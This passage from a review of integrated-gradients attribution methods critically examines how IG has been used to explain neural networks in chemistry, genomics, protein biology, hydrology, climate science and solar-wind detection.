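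Kovács and colleagues chose reactions with two plausible products and attributed the difference between their probabilities, so the scores show what makes the network prefer one product over the other. Attributing the probability of a single product would highlight too much, because every atom of the starting materials matters for writing the product correctly. The baseline replaced each symbol of the input with a full stop, which separates molecules in SMILES and carries no chemical information.

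Kovács and colleagues' first example was an epoxidation, which adds an oxygen across a double bond. The molecule had two double bonds, and the one with more carbon groups attached reacts faster. The network correctly favored this bond, with a probability of 0.43, but its lead over the other was only 0.025. Integrated gradients gave clearly positive scores to two methyl groups that make the bond more reactive. The network also predicted two further epoxidations correctly, and the researchers concluded that it was right for the right reason. Moving the methyl groups to the other double bond would have tested this more directly.

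Another example was a Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches a new group to a benzene ring. A group already on the ring influences where the new one goes. Fluorine directs it to the opposite side, called the para position, and the network predicted this correctly. But the fluorine had a low IG score, much lower than the reagent's. When Kovács and colleagues replaced the fluorine with groups that direct the new group to a different position, called meta, the network still predicted para, as the low score had suggested.

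One replacement group's score did correctly favour meta, but not strongly enough to change the prediction, so the network may have learned a little about directing groups. Learning more would have improved its accuracy very little, because always answering "para" would have been correct for about 98% of these reactions in the training data.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained the network on artificial sets of reactions and tested it on equal numbers of para and meta products. After training on equal numbers, it predicted both equally often. When only 10% of the training reactions were meta, it favoured para, though less so after longer training. When about 1% were meta, it never learned to predict meta. That last set also contained fewer kinds of meta-directing molecules, which may have made learning harder. But the network's success with balanced data shows that its design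 was not the obstacle.

The network did worse on a Diels–Alder reaction, giving the possible products a probability of 0. IG helps little when there is no sensible prediction to explain, so Kovács and colleagues looked for the training reactions whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the Diels–Alder reaction. The closest was an erroneous entry, and the next two were a different kind of reaction. The dataset contained only seven reactions that matched the Diels–Alder pattern.

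The researchers also found that many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training data. When they removed test reactions whose products were too similar to training products, the Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.9%, and to 74.6% with a stricter similarity limit. The new test sets also contained more rare types of reaction, so the similarity may not explain the whole drop. The researchers found the overlap by comparing molecules, not by using IG, but the case studies had given them a reason to doubt the original accuracy.

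### Similar molecules with different properties

For most real properties of a drug, no simple rule defines which atoms matter. *Coloring Molecules with Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Preclinical Relevance Assessment* (Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and colleagues, 2021) applied IG to graph networks that predict four such properties, including whether a molecule blocks a potassium channel in the heart, a dangerous side effect. The paper reports that the highlighted structures match motifs that chemists already associate with these properties. This makes the attributions plausible, but a network could use other features that the attributions fail to show.

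Pairs of similar molecules are a better reference. If two molecules share most of their atoms but differ greatly in activity, the atoms they don't share must be responsible, either directly or by changing the effect of the rest. Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues later used the largest shared structure of two molecules to label the atoms that ought to matter, and *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* uses these labels to evaluate attributions. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) uses such substructures in training, much as Liu and Avci did with lists of words.

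In *MolLedger*, Ji (2026) compared attributions with differences measured in laboratories. The data covered 14,539 molecules and properties such as solubility and how quickly liver cells break a drug down. Ji trained an ordinary graph network, applied IG and several other methods to it, and compared the results with MolLedger, Ji's own network, which predicts by adding up a score for each atom.

One of Ji's measures is leakage, the share of the change in attribution that falls on the atoms the two molecules have in common. Suppose that replacing one fragment raises the predicted value by 2.0, and the scores are as follows:

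| | First molecule | Second molecule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Replaced fragment | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The leakage is 0.8/(0.8 + 1.2), or 40%. If laboratory measurements also showed a rise of 2.0, the fragment's scores would account for only 1.2 of it.

IG and the other methods applied after training had high leakage, and their fragment scores matched the measured changes poorly. MolLedger did better on almost all properties. However, leakage is not always an error, because a new fragment can change how the shared atoms affect a property, and a faithful attribution should then change those atoms' scores too. Ji acknowledges that most of the properties can't be divided cleanly between the fragment and the rest of the molecule.

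Ji also examined the pairs with the largest measured changes in three properties. IG gave a sensible explanation for one of the changes, where the new molecule was slower to break down. Only IG and MolLedger reflected both reasons for it: the loss of furan, a ring that liver enzymes readily attack, and the gain of a polar group that makes the molecule less likely to enter liver cells. IG gave negative scores to both the old and new fragments in a pair that differed in solubility in fat, and positive scores to both in a pair that differed in solubility in water.

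Ji concludes that these last two results don't explain the changes. But IG compares each molecule with a baseline, not with the other molecule in the pair, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their signs. Replacing a fragment scored −0.9 with one scored −0.1, for example, would explain a rise of 0.8, although both scores are negative. MolLedger also has an advantage in any comparison with chemists' expectations, because its training rewards atom scores that follow standard chemical scales.

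Some recent studies still rely on inspecting a few pictures. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) uses IG to show how attributions shift in two activity cliffs among compounds related to verubecestat, an experimental drug for Alzheimer's disease. Two examples can illustrate what a network does but are too few to show that its attributions are generally right.

### Do the highlighted atoms touch the protein?

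A drug's position on its target provides another physical check. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied IG and three related methods to graph networks that predict how drugs and proteins interact. The methods often highlighted some of the same atoms, and these tended to be in direct contact with the protein.

All four methods use gradients and could share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The contacts with the protein are more independent evidence, but their value depends on how many of the drug's other atoms also touch the protein. In a tight pocket, almost every atom of a small molecule may touch the protein, so even randomly chosen atoms would often do so.

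Contact also doesn't show that an atom contributes to binding, or that the network uses it for that reason. A more demanding experiment would replace a highlighted atom in one version of a drug and a low-scoring atom in another, then measure how strongly each binds. Comparing the measurements with the network's predictions for both molecules would test the attribution and the chemistry separately.

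## What did it show about models of genes, cells and proteins?

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, then splices the copy by cutting out some stretches and joining the rest. It then usually builds a protein from the result. The amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene is called the gene's expression. Biologists train networks to predict these steps, often mainly to learn what drives them, such as which stretch of DNA attracts a protein.

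Researchers have used IG to recover known biology from networks that model genes, cells and proteins, but in several cases only after changing the baseline or averaging the scores of many models. The best-supported new finding from IG, backed by another team's experiments on mice, is that a particular protein helps control splicing in the liver.

### What is a missing letter?

A network receives each DNA letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the others. A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). No sequence of letters means "no information", so users of IG have to invent a baseline to represent it. *Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif* (2024), a study of mutations in antibody genes, used (0, 0, 0, 0) at every position. *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors*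 (2021), whose network predicts where certain proteins bind to DNA, used (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), as if each letter were equally likely.

Neither baseline encodes a real nucleotide. A shuffled copy of the sequence does, but the path from it to the original sequence still passes through inputs that match no nucleotide, such as (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) halfway between A and G.

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) showed that such inputs add noise to the gradients. The four numbers for a real letter always add up to 1, so the training and test data contain no examples of how the network should respond to other sums. Its gradients in the direction that changes the sum are therefore partly arbitrary.

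Suppose two networks give the same output for every real DNA sequence, but the second adds the term 5 × (sum − 1), where "sum" is the total of the four input values at one position. The term is 0 for any real letter, yet it raises all four slopes at that position by 5. If the first network's slopes are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the second's are 5.3, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9, so the position looks extremely important in the second network.

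Majdandzic and colleagues' correction, which takes one line of code, subtracts the mean of the four slopes from each slope. The mean here is 5, so the correction restores the original values.

The amount of noise in IG scores depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, an A at this position changes only the first number, from 0 to 1, so its score in the second network is 5.3. With the averaged letter as the baseline, the first number rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25 each, so the four scores add up to 0.75 × 5.3 − 0.25 × (4.9 + 4.9 + 4.9) = 0.3, the same as the corrected slope. A user who adds up the four scores from this baseline doesn't need a separate correction, because the four input numbers sum to 1 all along the path.

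### How much does the correction help?

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, in which they had planted motifs (short patterns that particular proteins recognise). They trained four kinds of convolutional network 50 times each and compared the attributions with the planted motifs. The correction consistently improved the match for plain gradients, IG, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, by what they call a substantial amount.

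They also measured the angle between each gradient and the directions that keep the sum at 1. The angle exceeded 30° at 20% to 40% of positions and 60° at 5% to 15%. Above 60°, the arbitrary part of the gradient is at least 1.7 times as large as the meaningful part. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, as one would expect if these slopes are left over from the starting weights and nothing in training removes them.

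The correct attributions for real DNA aren't known, so the researchers used the average attributions of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction moved single networks closer to this average where the angles were large. Averaging cancels random noise, so this result confirms that the correction removes noise, but not that the remaining attributions are right. The researchers' pictures of cleaner motifs in real sequences are weaker evidence, because they chose several sets of examples partly for how convincing the corrected version looked.

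### Which features control splicing?

Exons are the stretches of RNA that a cell keeps. Cells include some exons in every tissue and others only in certain tissues, so one gene can produce different proteins in the brain and the liver. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that predicts how often a cell includes a given exon in each of six mouse tissues.

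The network's input is not raw DNA but 1,357 measurements of the exon and its surroundings, such as lengths, counts of motifs and how little a stretch has changed during evolution. A baseline of zeros makes no sense for some of them, since no exon has a length of 0. Jha and colleagues tried several alternatives:

- The encoded zero is close to an average exon. They obtained it from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the measurements into fewer numbers and reconstructs them, by setting the compressed numbers to 0.
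- The median baseline uses typical exons that every tissue includes, so the scores show what sets a brain exon apart from an ordinary one.
- Curved paths stay closer to real data. One kind is a straight line between the compressed versions of the two exons, and another moves through a chain of similar exons.

They also added a statistical test that counts a feature as significant if exons that the brain treats differently give it larger attributions than a random set of exons does. They merged the measurements into 781 groups so that attribution wouldn't be split among near-duplicates. The table shows how many groups were significant for brain exons.

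| Baseline | Straight path | Curved paths |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 24, 85 and 488 |
| Encoded zero | 73 | 354 to 534 |
| Median of always-included exons | 621 | Similar to the straight path |

Plain IG (top left cell) found nothing, probably because all exons differ from zero in much the same way, so brain exons do not stand out. With the median baseline, the straight path worked as well as the curved ones, which suggests the baseline mattered more than the path.

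The list contains 621 groups, four-fifths of the total, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list is not necessarily better. The test found no significant features when they compared two random sets of exons, so chance alone does not explain the list. But a network trained on only the best 70 to 100 groups predicted brain splicing about as well as one trained on more, so most of the list was redundant for that purpose.

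The researchers also checked the lists against known splicing features, and the median baseline did better than Deep SHAP, another attribution method. However, they had kept only the known features that differ strongly between brain exons and always-included exons. This choice favours the median baseline over the encoded zero, because the median baseline also compares those two groups. It does not explain the lead over Deep SHAP, which also used always-included exons as its reference.

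### A splicing regulator in the liver

Jha and colleagues then applied the method to exons that the liver splices differently from other tissues, using the encoded-zero and median baselines. One significant feature matched the motif of the protein A1CF. Biologists knew few regulators of liver splicing, and they knew A1CF mainly for its part in RNA editing, which changes single letters of RNA.

While Jha and colleagues were preparing their paper, another team published data from mice without the A1CF gene and reported splicing changes in about 80 genes in the liver. Jha and colleagues reanalysed the data and found 171 exons that responded to the loss of A1CF. These overlapped significantly with the exons that the liver splices differently. The other team had also mapped where A1CF attaches to RNA in the mouse liver, and it attached near a significant share of the liver exons.

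Removing the gene directly tests whether A1CF affects splicing, without relying on the network or IG. The evidence would be stronger if Jha and colleagues had published their prediction before the experiment. The experiment also leaves open how A1CF works, because the position of the motif did not clearly determine whether A1CF promoted or blocked an exon. The researchers did not use the zero baseline on the liver, so the result doesn't show that plain IG would have missed A1CF.

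A later study of tumours, *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* (2022), used the same approach with the median of normal tissue as its baseline.

### Do protein models look at the working parts?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and often only a few of them directly carry out its function. The active site of an enzyme, for example, consists of the amino acids that take part in the chemical reaction. Public databases record such sites for many proteins. In *Insights into the inner workings of transformer models for protein function prediction*, Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2024) used these records to check IG's attributions for ProtBert, a protein language model with 420 million parameters.

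They trained ProtBert further on two tasks. One was to assign about 5,000 labels for function and location, such as "membrane" or "catalytic activity", and the other was to sort enzymes into six classes. They then tested the attributions in four steps:

1. For each protein, compute an IG score for every amino acid.
2. Correlate the scores with a list that has a 1 for each amino acid in a recorded site and a 0 for the rest.
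3. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to determine whether the correlations tend to be positive across all the test proteins with that label.
4. Repeat this for each of the 480 attention heads inside the model (16 in each of 30 layers), and correct for the number of tests.

For the heads, the path is a straight line between the input embeddings, and the model's earlier layers turn that line into a curve, much as in conductance.

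For the input as a whole, attributions for "membrane" matched the segments of a protein that cross the cell membrane, but attributions for "catalytic activity" did not match active sites, and those for "binding" did not match binding sites. In the enzyme task, attributions matched both active sites and binding sites in five of the six classes. That task had many more proteins with recorded sites, often several hundred per class, which made a weak match easier to detect.

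Inside the model, several attention heads matched the membrane segments and contributed positively to the "membrane" label. For "catalytic activity", some heads matched active sites, although the input scores had not. For "binding", heads matched membrane segments and certain known sequence patterns, but still did not match binding sites. Matching membrane segments is therefore not specific to the membrane label. ProtBert may have learned to recognise these segments before the extra training, since the input scores also matched them when Wenzel and colleagues trained only the final classifier.

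### What does a match with known biology prove?

A significant match across many proteins is better evidence than a few well-chosen pictures. It shows that the network and IG together pick up something related to the recorded sites, because random errors would not match those sites so often. But it doesn't show what the network responds to. Membrane segments consist largely of water-repelling amino acids, so a network that responded to any water-repelling amino acid would also produce a match.

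Significance also doesn't show that the match is close. Dickson, Mouline and colleagues (2026) measured how close it is in *Semi-supervised retrieval of functional residues through the integration of protein language models*, using ESM-C, a newer protein language model that they had trained to predict function. They used an AUC like the one for molecules, comparing amino acids inside a recorded site with those outside it. The last column shows a method that uses no information about function. It hides amino acids, has the original language model predict them, and ranks highest those predicted with the most certainty.

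| Recorded sites | IG | Best of four attribution methods | Certainty of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic sites | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Domains (large functional units) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Short linear motifs | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Regions that help proteins form droplets | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

For catalytic sites, IG scored barely above the chance level of 0.5. The certainty method does well there because evolution rarely changes these amino acids, which makes them easy to predict. Attributions clearly did better than the certainty method only for short linear motifs, which vary much more between related proteins.

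The two studies are compatible, since a weak tendency can be statistically significant across hundreds of proteins. They also condensed the scores differently. Wenzel and colleagues summed the scores for each amino acid, while Dickson and colleagues took the magnitude of the score vector, which discards the sign.

IG may be faithful despite a low AUC, because a classifier can recognise an enzyme by its resemblance to related enzymes anywhere along the chain, without using the catalytic site. A faithful attribution would then mark the parts that resemble those enzymes and miss the site. But a biologist looking for the working parts of an unfamiliar protein would do better to start with the language model's certainty.

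### Averaging over many models of gene expression

A gene expression profile lists the activity of thousands of genes in a sample, and groups of genes rise and fall in activity together. Two networks can therefore make equally good predictions from different genes. IG may then give a biologist two different lists of important genes, even if it describes each network correctly.

Suppose that one gene truly affects the outcome and that genes A, B and C tend to vary with it. Three networks, trained on slightly different samples, have these attributions:

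| | True gene | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each network ranks a wrong gene first, but the average of their scores ranks the true gene first. Because IG is linear, this average is exactly the IG score for a model that averages the three networks' outputs. Averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes, because if all three ranked the same wrong gene first, the average would too.

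In *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, Janizek (2022) tested this idea on 240 datasets with known answers. Some contained artificial gene activity, either independent or correlated in groups, and others contained real gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In every dataset, the outcome was an invented function of a few randomly chosen genes, ranging from a simple sum to a rule in which genes affect the outcome only in combination. Janizek then measured how many of those genes appeared near the top of each model's ranking.

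When the genes were independent and the output was a simple sum, every method recovered the genes perfectly. With real gene profiles, all methods tended to do poorly, and choosing the most accurate model did not solve the problem. Some types of model were better than others at both making predictions and recovering genes, but among 20 models of the same type, accuracy had no significant correlation with recovery.

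Averaging over many copies improved recovery of the chosen genes for all types of model. It also raised the similarity between attributions from resampled versions of the data from 0.77 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Some of that rise is automatic because averages vary less than single values, so the improved recovery is stronger evidence that averaging helps. Janizek used Shapley values for the main comparison and confirmed that averaging also helped with IG and DeepLIFT.

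He then studied real drug combinations, using data from the tumour cells of 285 leukaemia patients, on which researchers had tested about 130 pairs of 46 drugs. The models predicted synergy, meaning that two drugs together work better than their separate effects suggest. Averaged over 100 models, the attributions pointed to a group of genes related to how far blood cells have matured, and the activity of these genes helped predict synergy for many pairs.

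This finding supports averaging but not IG itself, because Janizek used Shapley values to explain the 100 XGBoost models. These models are built from decision trees and have no gradients, which IG requires.

### Which genes reveal a cancer?

The same instability appears in *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026). Their network, Dynomap, arranges genes on a two-dimensional map and classifies the map as an image. They applied it to RNA from blood samples to detect cancer and identify its type, and used IG to find the most influential genes.

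Mostafa and colleagues trained the network once on 4,000 genes whose activity varied widely and once on a panel of 622 genes that earlier researchers had selected. With the panel, the network's accuracy in identifying cancer type rose from 80.7% to 92.0%, and the highest-scoring genes changed. Some change was inevitable, because a gene outside the panel can't receive a score. They interpret the rest as a sign that the network adapts to the available genes. If so, a high score shows only that a gene is useful to that particular network, which isn't enough to make it a cancer gene in the biologist's sense.

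Mostafa and colleagues support the high-scoring genes, such as *NFATC3*, *RABEP2* and *BIRC3* for prostate cancer, with earlier publications rather than new laboratory experiments. But researchers have linked so many genes to cancer that a supporting paper exists for much of almost any list. Counting the papers for an equal number of randomly chosen genes would show whether IG had done better than chance. Dickson and colleagues compared their scores with existing databases, so neither of these 2026 studies experimentally tested a new biological claim based on IG.

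### Changing the letters instead

For DNA and RNA, a researcher can avoid baselines and paths by changing each letter to every alternative and recording how the model's output changes. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* (2024), a review, describes this technique, in silico saturation mutagenesis, as common in computational biology. Majdandzic and colleagues note that it needs no gradient correction because every altered sequence is a real one. It also estimates the effect of changing a particular letter, which is what a geneticist usually wants to know about a patient's mutation.

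The main drawback of changing one letter at a time is that it can miss letters that act together. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either one is enough for a protein to bind. Damaging one copy changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. IG can give each copy half the credit, because it also measures slopes where both are only partly present. Changing letters in pairs would reveal that either copy is enough, but *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) points out that the number of combinations grows quickly. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 single changes and about 179,000 double ones, whereas Majdandzic and colleagues computed IG with 20 steps.

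Direct mutation is therefore a standard method, but it has not replaced gradients. Jha and colleagues mention a study of DNA-binding proteins in which the two methods performed about equally well. The 2024 study of antibody genes also used IG, on stretches of 15 letters. Testing every single-letter change in a stretch that short takes 45 runs of the network, fewer than the 50 steps the study used for IG.

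## What did it show about models of rivers, weather, space and physical measurements?

Physical scientists can check attributions in ways that are rarely possible for text or medical images, because they know many of the laws governing the systems they study and can simulate data in which every input's exact contribution is known. In models of rivers, weather and space, IG has mostly recovered patterns that scientists already expected. One team also used it to decide how far a measurement should extend.

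### How many days of weather affect a river?

Rain can reach a river within days, while snow may lie on the ground for months before it melts. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network given only weather and river flow data learns this difference. They trained one LSTM, a network with a memory, for each of two US river basins. In the Clearwater River basin, 56% of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, compared with none in the Little River basin.

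Each network received five daily weather measurements for 365 days and predicted the flow on the last day. The networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

The researchers turned the attributions into a number of days as follows:

1. Compute IG for one predicted flow, using 1,000 steps and a baseline of zeros.
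2. Add up the scores of the five measurements for each day.
3. Find the earliest day on which this total changes by more than 0.002 from one day to the next.
4. Count the days from there to the prediction.

Kratzert and colleagues rescaled the measurements so that zero meant the average. The baseline therefore represents a year in which every day has the same average temperature and sunshine, and the same light rain. The scores measure the effect of departures from that weather.

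| | Snow-fed basin | Rain-fed basin |
|---|---|---|
| Days of influence in the dry summer | Fewer than 10–20 | 10–15 |
| Longest influence | 140–150 days | About 120 days |
| When it is longest | From about April to early June, as the snow melts | Late in the wet season |

The short summer influence and the long spring influence in the snow-fed basin both match what hydrologists expect. But a long influence alone is not a sign of snowmelt, because the influence also reaches 120 days in the rain-fed basin, which has no snow. The timing is better evidence, since the influence in the snow-fed basin grows through the winter, stays level during the melt and then drops sharply.

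Kratzert and colleagues conclude that during the melt the network uses information from the entire winter. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the number of past days the network uses stays level at 145 from mid-April to early June. In mid-April, 145 days reach back to November, but in early June they reach back only to January. If the network were still using the first snow of the season, the number of days should keep growing until that snow had melted.

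The counting rule also affects the result because it responds to changes between neighbouring days. It would not count a long dry spell in which every day has nearly the same score, even if the network used all of it. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.002 by trial to filter out noise.

Kratzert and colleagues then examined the memory cells of the network for the snow-fed basin. The value of one of the ten cells rose and fell with the amount of snow on the ground, as estimated by an established hydrological model. They applied IG to this cell instead of to the predicted flow. In the example they show, precipitation raised the cell's value, sunshine lowered it, and the inputs mattered only when temperatures were near or below freezing.

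This is a more specific match than the number of days, because it includes the direction of each effect. But snow and sunshine both follow the seasons, so a cell that only tracked the time of year would also correlate with snow. Cells correlated more strongly with simulated groundwater in the rain-fed basin, although groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow there (44% compared with 66%). The researchers could not explain this.

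A direct test would be to raise the winter temperatures in the input by a few degrees and leave the precipitation unchanged. A network that had learned about snow should then predict more flow in winter and a smaller peak in spring.

### From daily scores to the causes of floods

*River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe* (Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler, 2022) used the same kind of network to classify floods by cause. The study covered 1,077 European river basins between 1950 and 2020 and counted each year's highest flow as a flood. The inputs were precipitation, temperature and day length over the previous 180 days.

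For each basin, they trained ten networks on different parts of the record and averaged the ten sets of IG scores for every flood. They added up the scores from the last seven days separately from the earlier ones, then used cluster analysis to group floods with similar totals. An invented example shows how such totals can suggest a cause. Each number is a contribution to the predicted flow, in millimetres per day:

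| | Flood A | Flood B | Flood C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation in the last 7 days | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Earlier precipitation | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Temperature in the last 7 days | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total rise above the baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Likely cause | Recent rain | Rain on soil that was already wet | Melting snow |

Because of completeness, the researchers can add up daily scores this way without losing any of the total. The last row is an interpretation, because none of the inputs measures soil moisture or snow. A hydrologist infers wet soil from the influence of old rain, and melting snow from the combination of old precipitation and recent warmth.

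Jiang and colleagues found three main patterns among 53,968 floods, which they associate with these three causes. More than half of the basins had a combination of causes, and recent rain on wet soil dominated in a third. Over the 70 years, floods from melting snow became significantly less common and floods from recent rain more common, as expected in a warming climate.

The researchers argue that clustering avoids much of the arbitrariness of older methods, which sort floods by fixed thresholds for quantities such as the amount of snowmelt. They still had to choose where to divide recent weather from earlier weather. They tested several other choices, and their conclusions stayed the same when they used 90 days of weather instead of 180, and when they used only the scores from networks that had not trained on the flood in question.

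The 90-day result also limits what the snowmelt label can mean. A network given 90 days of weather data has no record of December snowfall when it predicts an April flood. The label must therefore depend largely on conditions closer to the flood, and the attributions don't trace all of the water back to the snowfall.

Day length raises a similar problem. It can't cause a flood, but it indicates the season, so it can serve as a rough substitute for the amount of snow on the ground. It improved accuracy most in northern Europe. If the scores attribute some of snowmelt's effect to day length, they may understate a change in the climate, because day length on a given date is the same every year.

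Agreement with the expected effects of warming is reassuring but indirect evidence. Satellite records of snow cover would be a more independent test, showing whether snow was present before each flood in the snowmelt group and disappeared during it. Another option is to compare each flood's label with the one assigned by Kemter and colleagues, who in 2020 used fixed thresholds to classify about 174,000 European flood peaks.

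### Rain forecasts and atmospheric theory

*Deep learning for twelve hour precipitation forecasts* (Espeholt et al., 2022) applied IG to MetNet-2, a Google network that forecasts rain in the United States up to 12 hours ahead. The researchers compared the attributions with quasi-geostrophic theory, an approximation that meteorologists use for large weather systems. In this theory, air tends to rise, and rain to form, where the wind high in the atmosphere brings in stronger rotation. They concluded that the network appeared to emulate the theory.

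The attributions support the weaker claim that the network uses some of the same quantities as the theory. Rotation in the upper atmosphere often precedes rain, so any accurate forecaster is likely to use it. A network could learn this association without learning how the rotation, the wind and the rising air depend on each other.

A physics-based weather model could provide an independent test. Researchers could run it from two sets of starting conditions that differ only in the strength of one high-altitude disturbance, give both sets to the network, and compare the change in the network's forecast with the change in the simulation. The theory predicts where rain should increase before anyone looks at an attribution.

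### Climate data with exact answers

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a known-answer test for climate research. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature in which nearby points varied together, as they do in the real ocean. They calculated an output for each map by applying a separate nonlinear function to the temperature at every point and adding up the results, so the value of each function is that point's exact contribution to the output.

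Suppose that the contribution of one point rises by 1 for the first degree above normal and by 3 for each degree after that. At 2 degrees above normal, the exact contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. The methods would give:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope at the input | 3 |
| Slope times value | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| IG with normal temperature as the baseline | Average slope of 2 × 2 degrees | 4 |

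Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on the artificial data until its predictions were almost perfect, then compared each method's map with the exact contributions. IG's map was among the closest. Plain gradients, which measure sensitivity rather than contribution, did poorly.

If the network had learned the formula exactly, IG would match the contributions, apart from small errors in the sum over steps. The slope for each point would depend only on the temperature at that point, so the path could not mix up the contributions. Any larger error must come from the network having learned a slightly different formula, which can happen even when its predictions are very good, as with genes that vary together.

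No two points interact in the formula, so the test covers only part of what can go wrong. When features interact, as in the earlier product x₁ · x₂, there is no single exact answer to compare the scores with.

### Two baselines, two questions

In *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), the same researchers trained a network on climate simulations to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate how much the world had warmed. Different baselines gave substantially different attributions, and the researchers argue that each baseline can be used to answer a different scientific question.

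A world with two regions of equal size shows why. Suppose a network predicts the global average temperature as 0.5 × tropics + 0.5 × Arctic. This year the tropics are at 26.5 °C instead of the normal 26 °C, and the Arctic is at −7 °C instead of −10 °C. The network predicts 9.75 °C, compared with 8 °C in a normal year.

| Baseline | Tropics | Arctic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C in both regions | +13.25 | −3.5 | 9.75 |
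| Long-term average of each region | +0.25 | +1.5 | 1.75 |

With the first baseline, the scores account for the difference between the world's temperature of 9.75 °C and 0 °C, and the Arctic has a negative score because it is below freezing. With the second, they account for this year being 1.75 °C warmer than normal, and the Arctic contributes the most. The arithmetic in the first row is correct, but the row would mislead someone who wanted to know where the warming had occurred.

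The zero baseline also depends on the unit of temperature. Switching from degrees Celsius to kelvins moves it to about −273 °C, which changes the Arctic's score from −3.5 to about +133. With the long-term average as the baseline, the scores stay the same, because a difference of one kelvin equals a difference of one degree Celsius.

### A new sign of colliding solar winds?

The solar wind is a flow of charged particles from the Sun. Where a fast stream catches up with a slow one, the particles bunch up and form a stream interaction region, which can disturb the Earth's magnetic field. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise these regions in measurements from the Wind spacecraft.

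The network received eleven measurements every ten minutes for six days and estimated the probability that the spacecraft was inside such a region at each moment. The researchers had 676 events from an expert catalogue and kept 102 for testing. In the test events, 85% of the moments the network flagged were inside a region according to the catalogue, and the network found 72% of all the moments the catalogue placed inside one.

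For IG, they used the average of the first 20 hours of each sequence as the baseline, so the scores reflect changes from the quiet wind before the event. They took the absolute value of each score and calculated each measurement's share of the total. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which they lined up all 676 events at the boundary between the two streams and averaged them.

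| Measurement | Share of attribution | Average pattern near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Proton density | 24.3% | Peaks |
| Magnetic field strength | 21.6% | Peaks |
| Temperature | 13.9% | Rises |
| Speed | 12.1% | Rises |
| East–west flow angle | 7.4% | Dips by 2–3 degrees |
| East–west velocity | 6.2% | Shifts by 10–20 km/s |
| North–south flow angle | 5.9% | Roughly steady |
| North–south velocity | 3.8% | Nearly constant |
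| Three components of the magnetic field | Under 3% each | Roughly steady |

The first four rows are the classic signs of a stream interaction region. The two east–west measurements record the sideways deflection of the wind. Mayank and colleagues present this deflection as a consistent sign of such a region, one that scientists had not properly quantified, and put its share at 13–17%. They acknowledge that earlier simulations and observations had reported the deflection, and their contribution is the ranking.

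The averaged events confirm that the deflection is real, but they don't show that the network relies on it. They also include the 473 events the network trained on.

The shares are less impressive than they appear. If the network used all eleven measurements equally, any two would together receive 18%, more than the deflection did. The north–south flow angle hardly changes on average, yet it received 5.9%, almost as much as the 6.2% for east–west velocity. The angle may matter in individual events, but random variation can also produce a share this large, because scores can't cancel out once their signs are removed.

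Retraining the network without the two east–west measurements would be a better test. Both would have to be removed, because either can replace the other. If the network did just as well without them, the deflection would be a real feature of these regions but not necessary for detecting them. Mayank and colleagues report no such experiment.

The title's claim about "precursors" needs separate evidence. In several test events, the network's probability began to rise two to five hours before the catalogue's start time. However, the network receives all six days of data at once, so its estimate for an early moment can draw on later data that a forecaster would not have. The researchers also fed the network one event in stages, as if the data were arriving live, and the probability rose as the region passed the spacecraft. This is a fairer test of early detection, but one event isn't enough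 to establish how many hours of warning to expect.

The six-day windows may also have made the task easier. Each had the boundary between the streams at its centre, so the network could have learned to mark a region there. The live test is some evidence against this, because the region was not in the centre at first. Comparing the network with a rule that always marks the same central hours would show how much of its performance could come from position alone.

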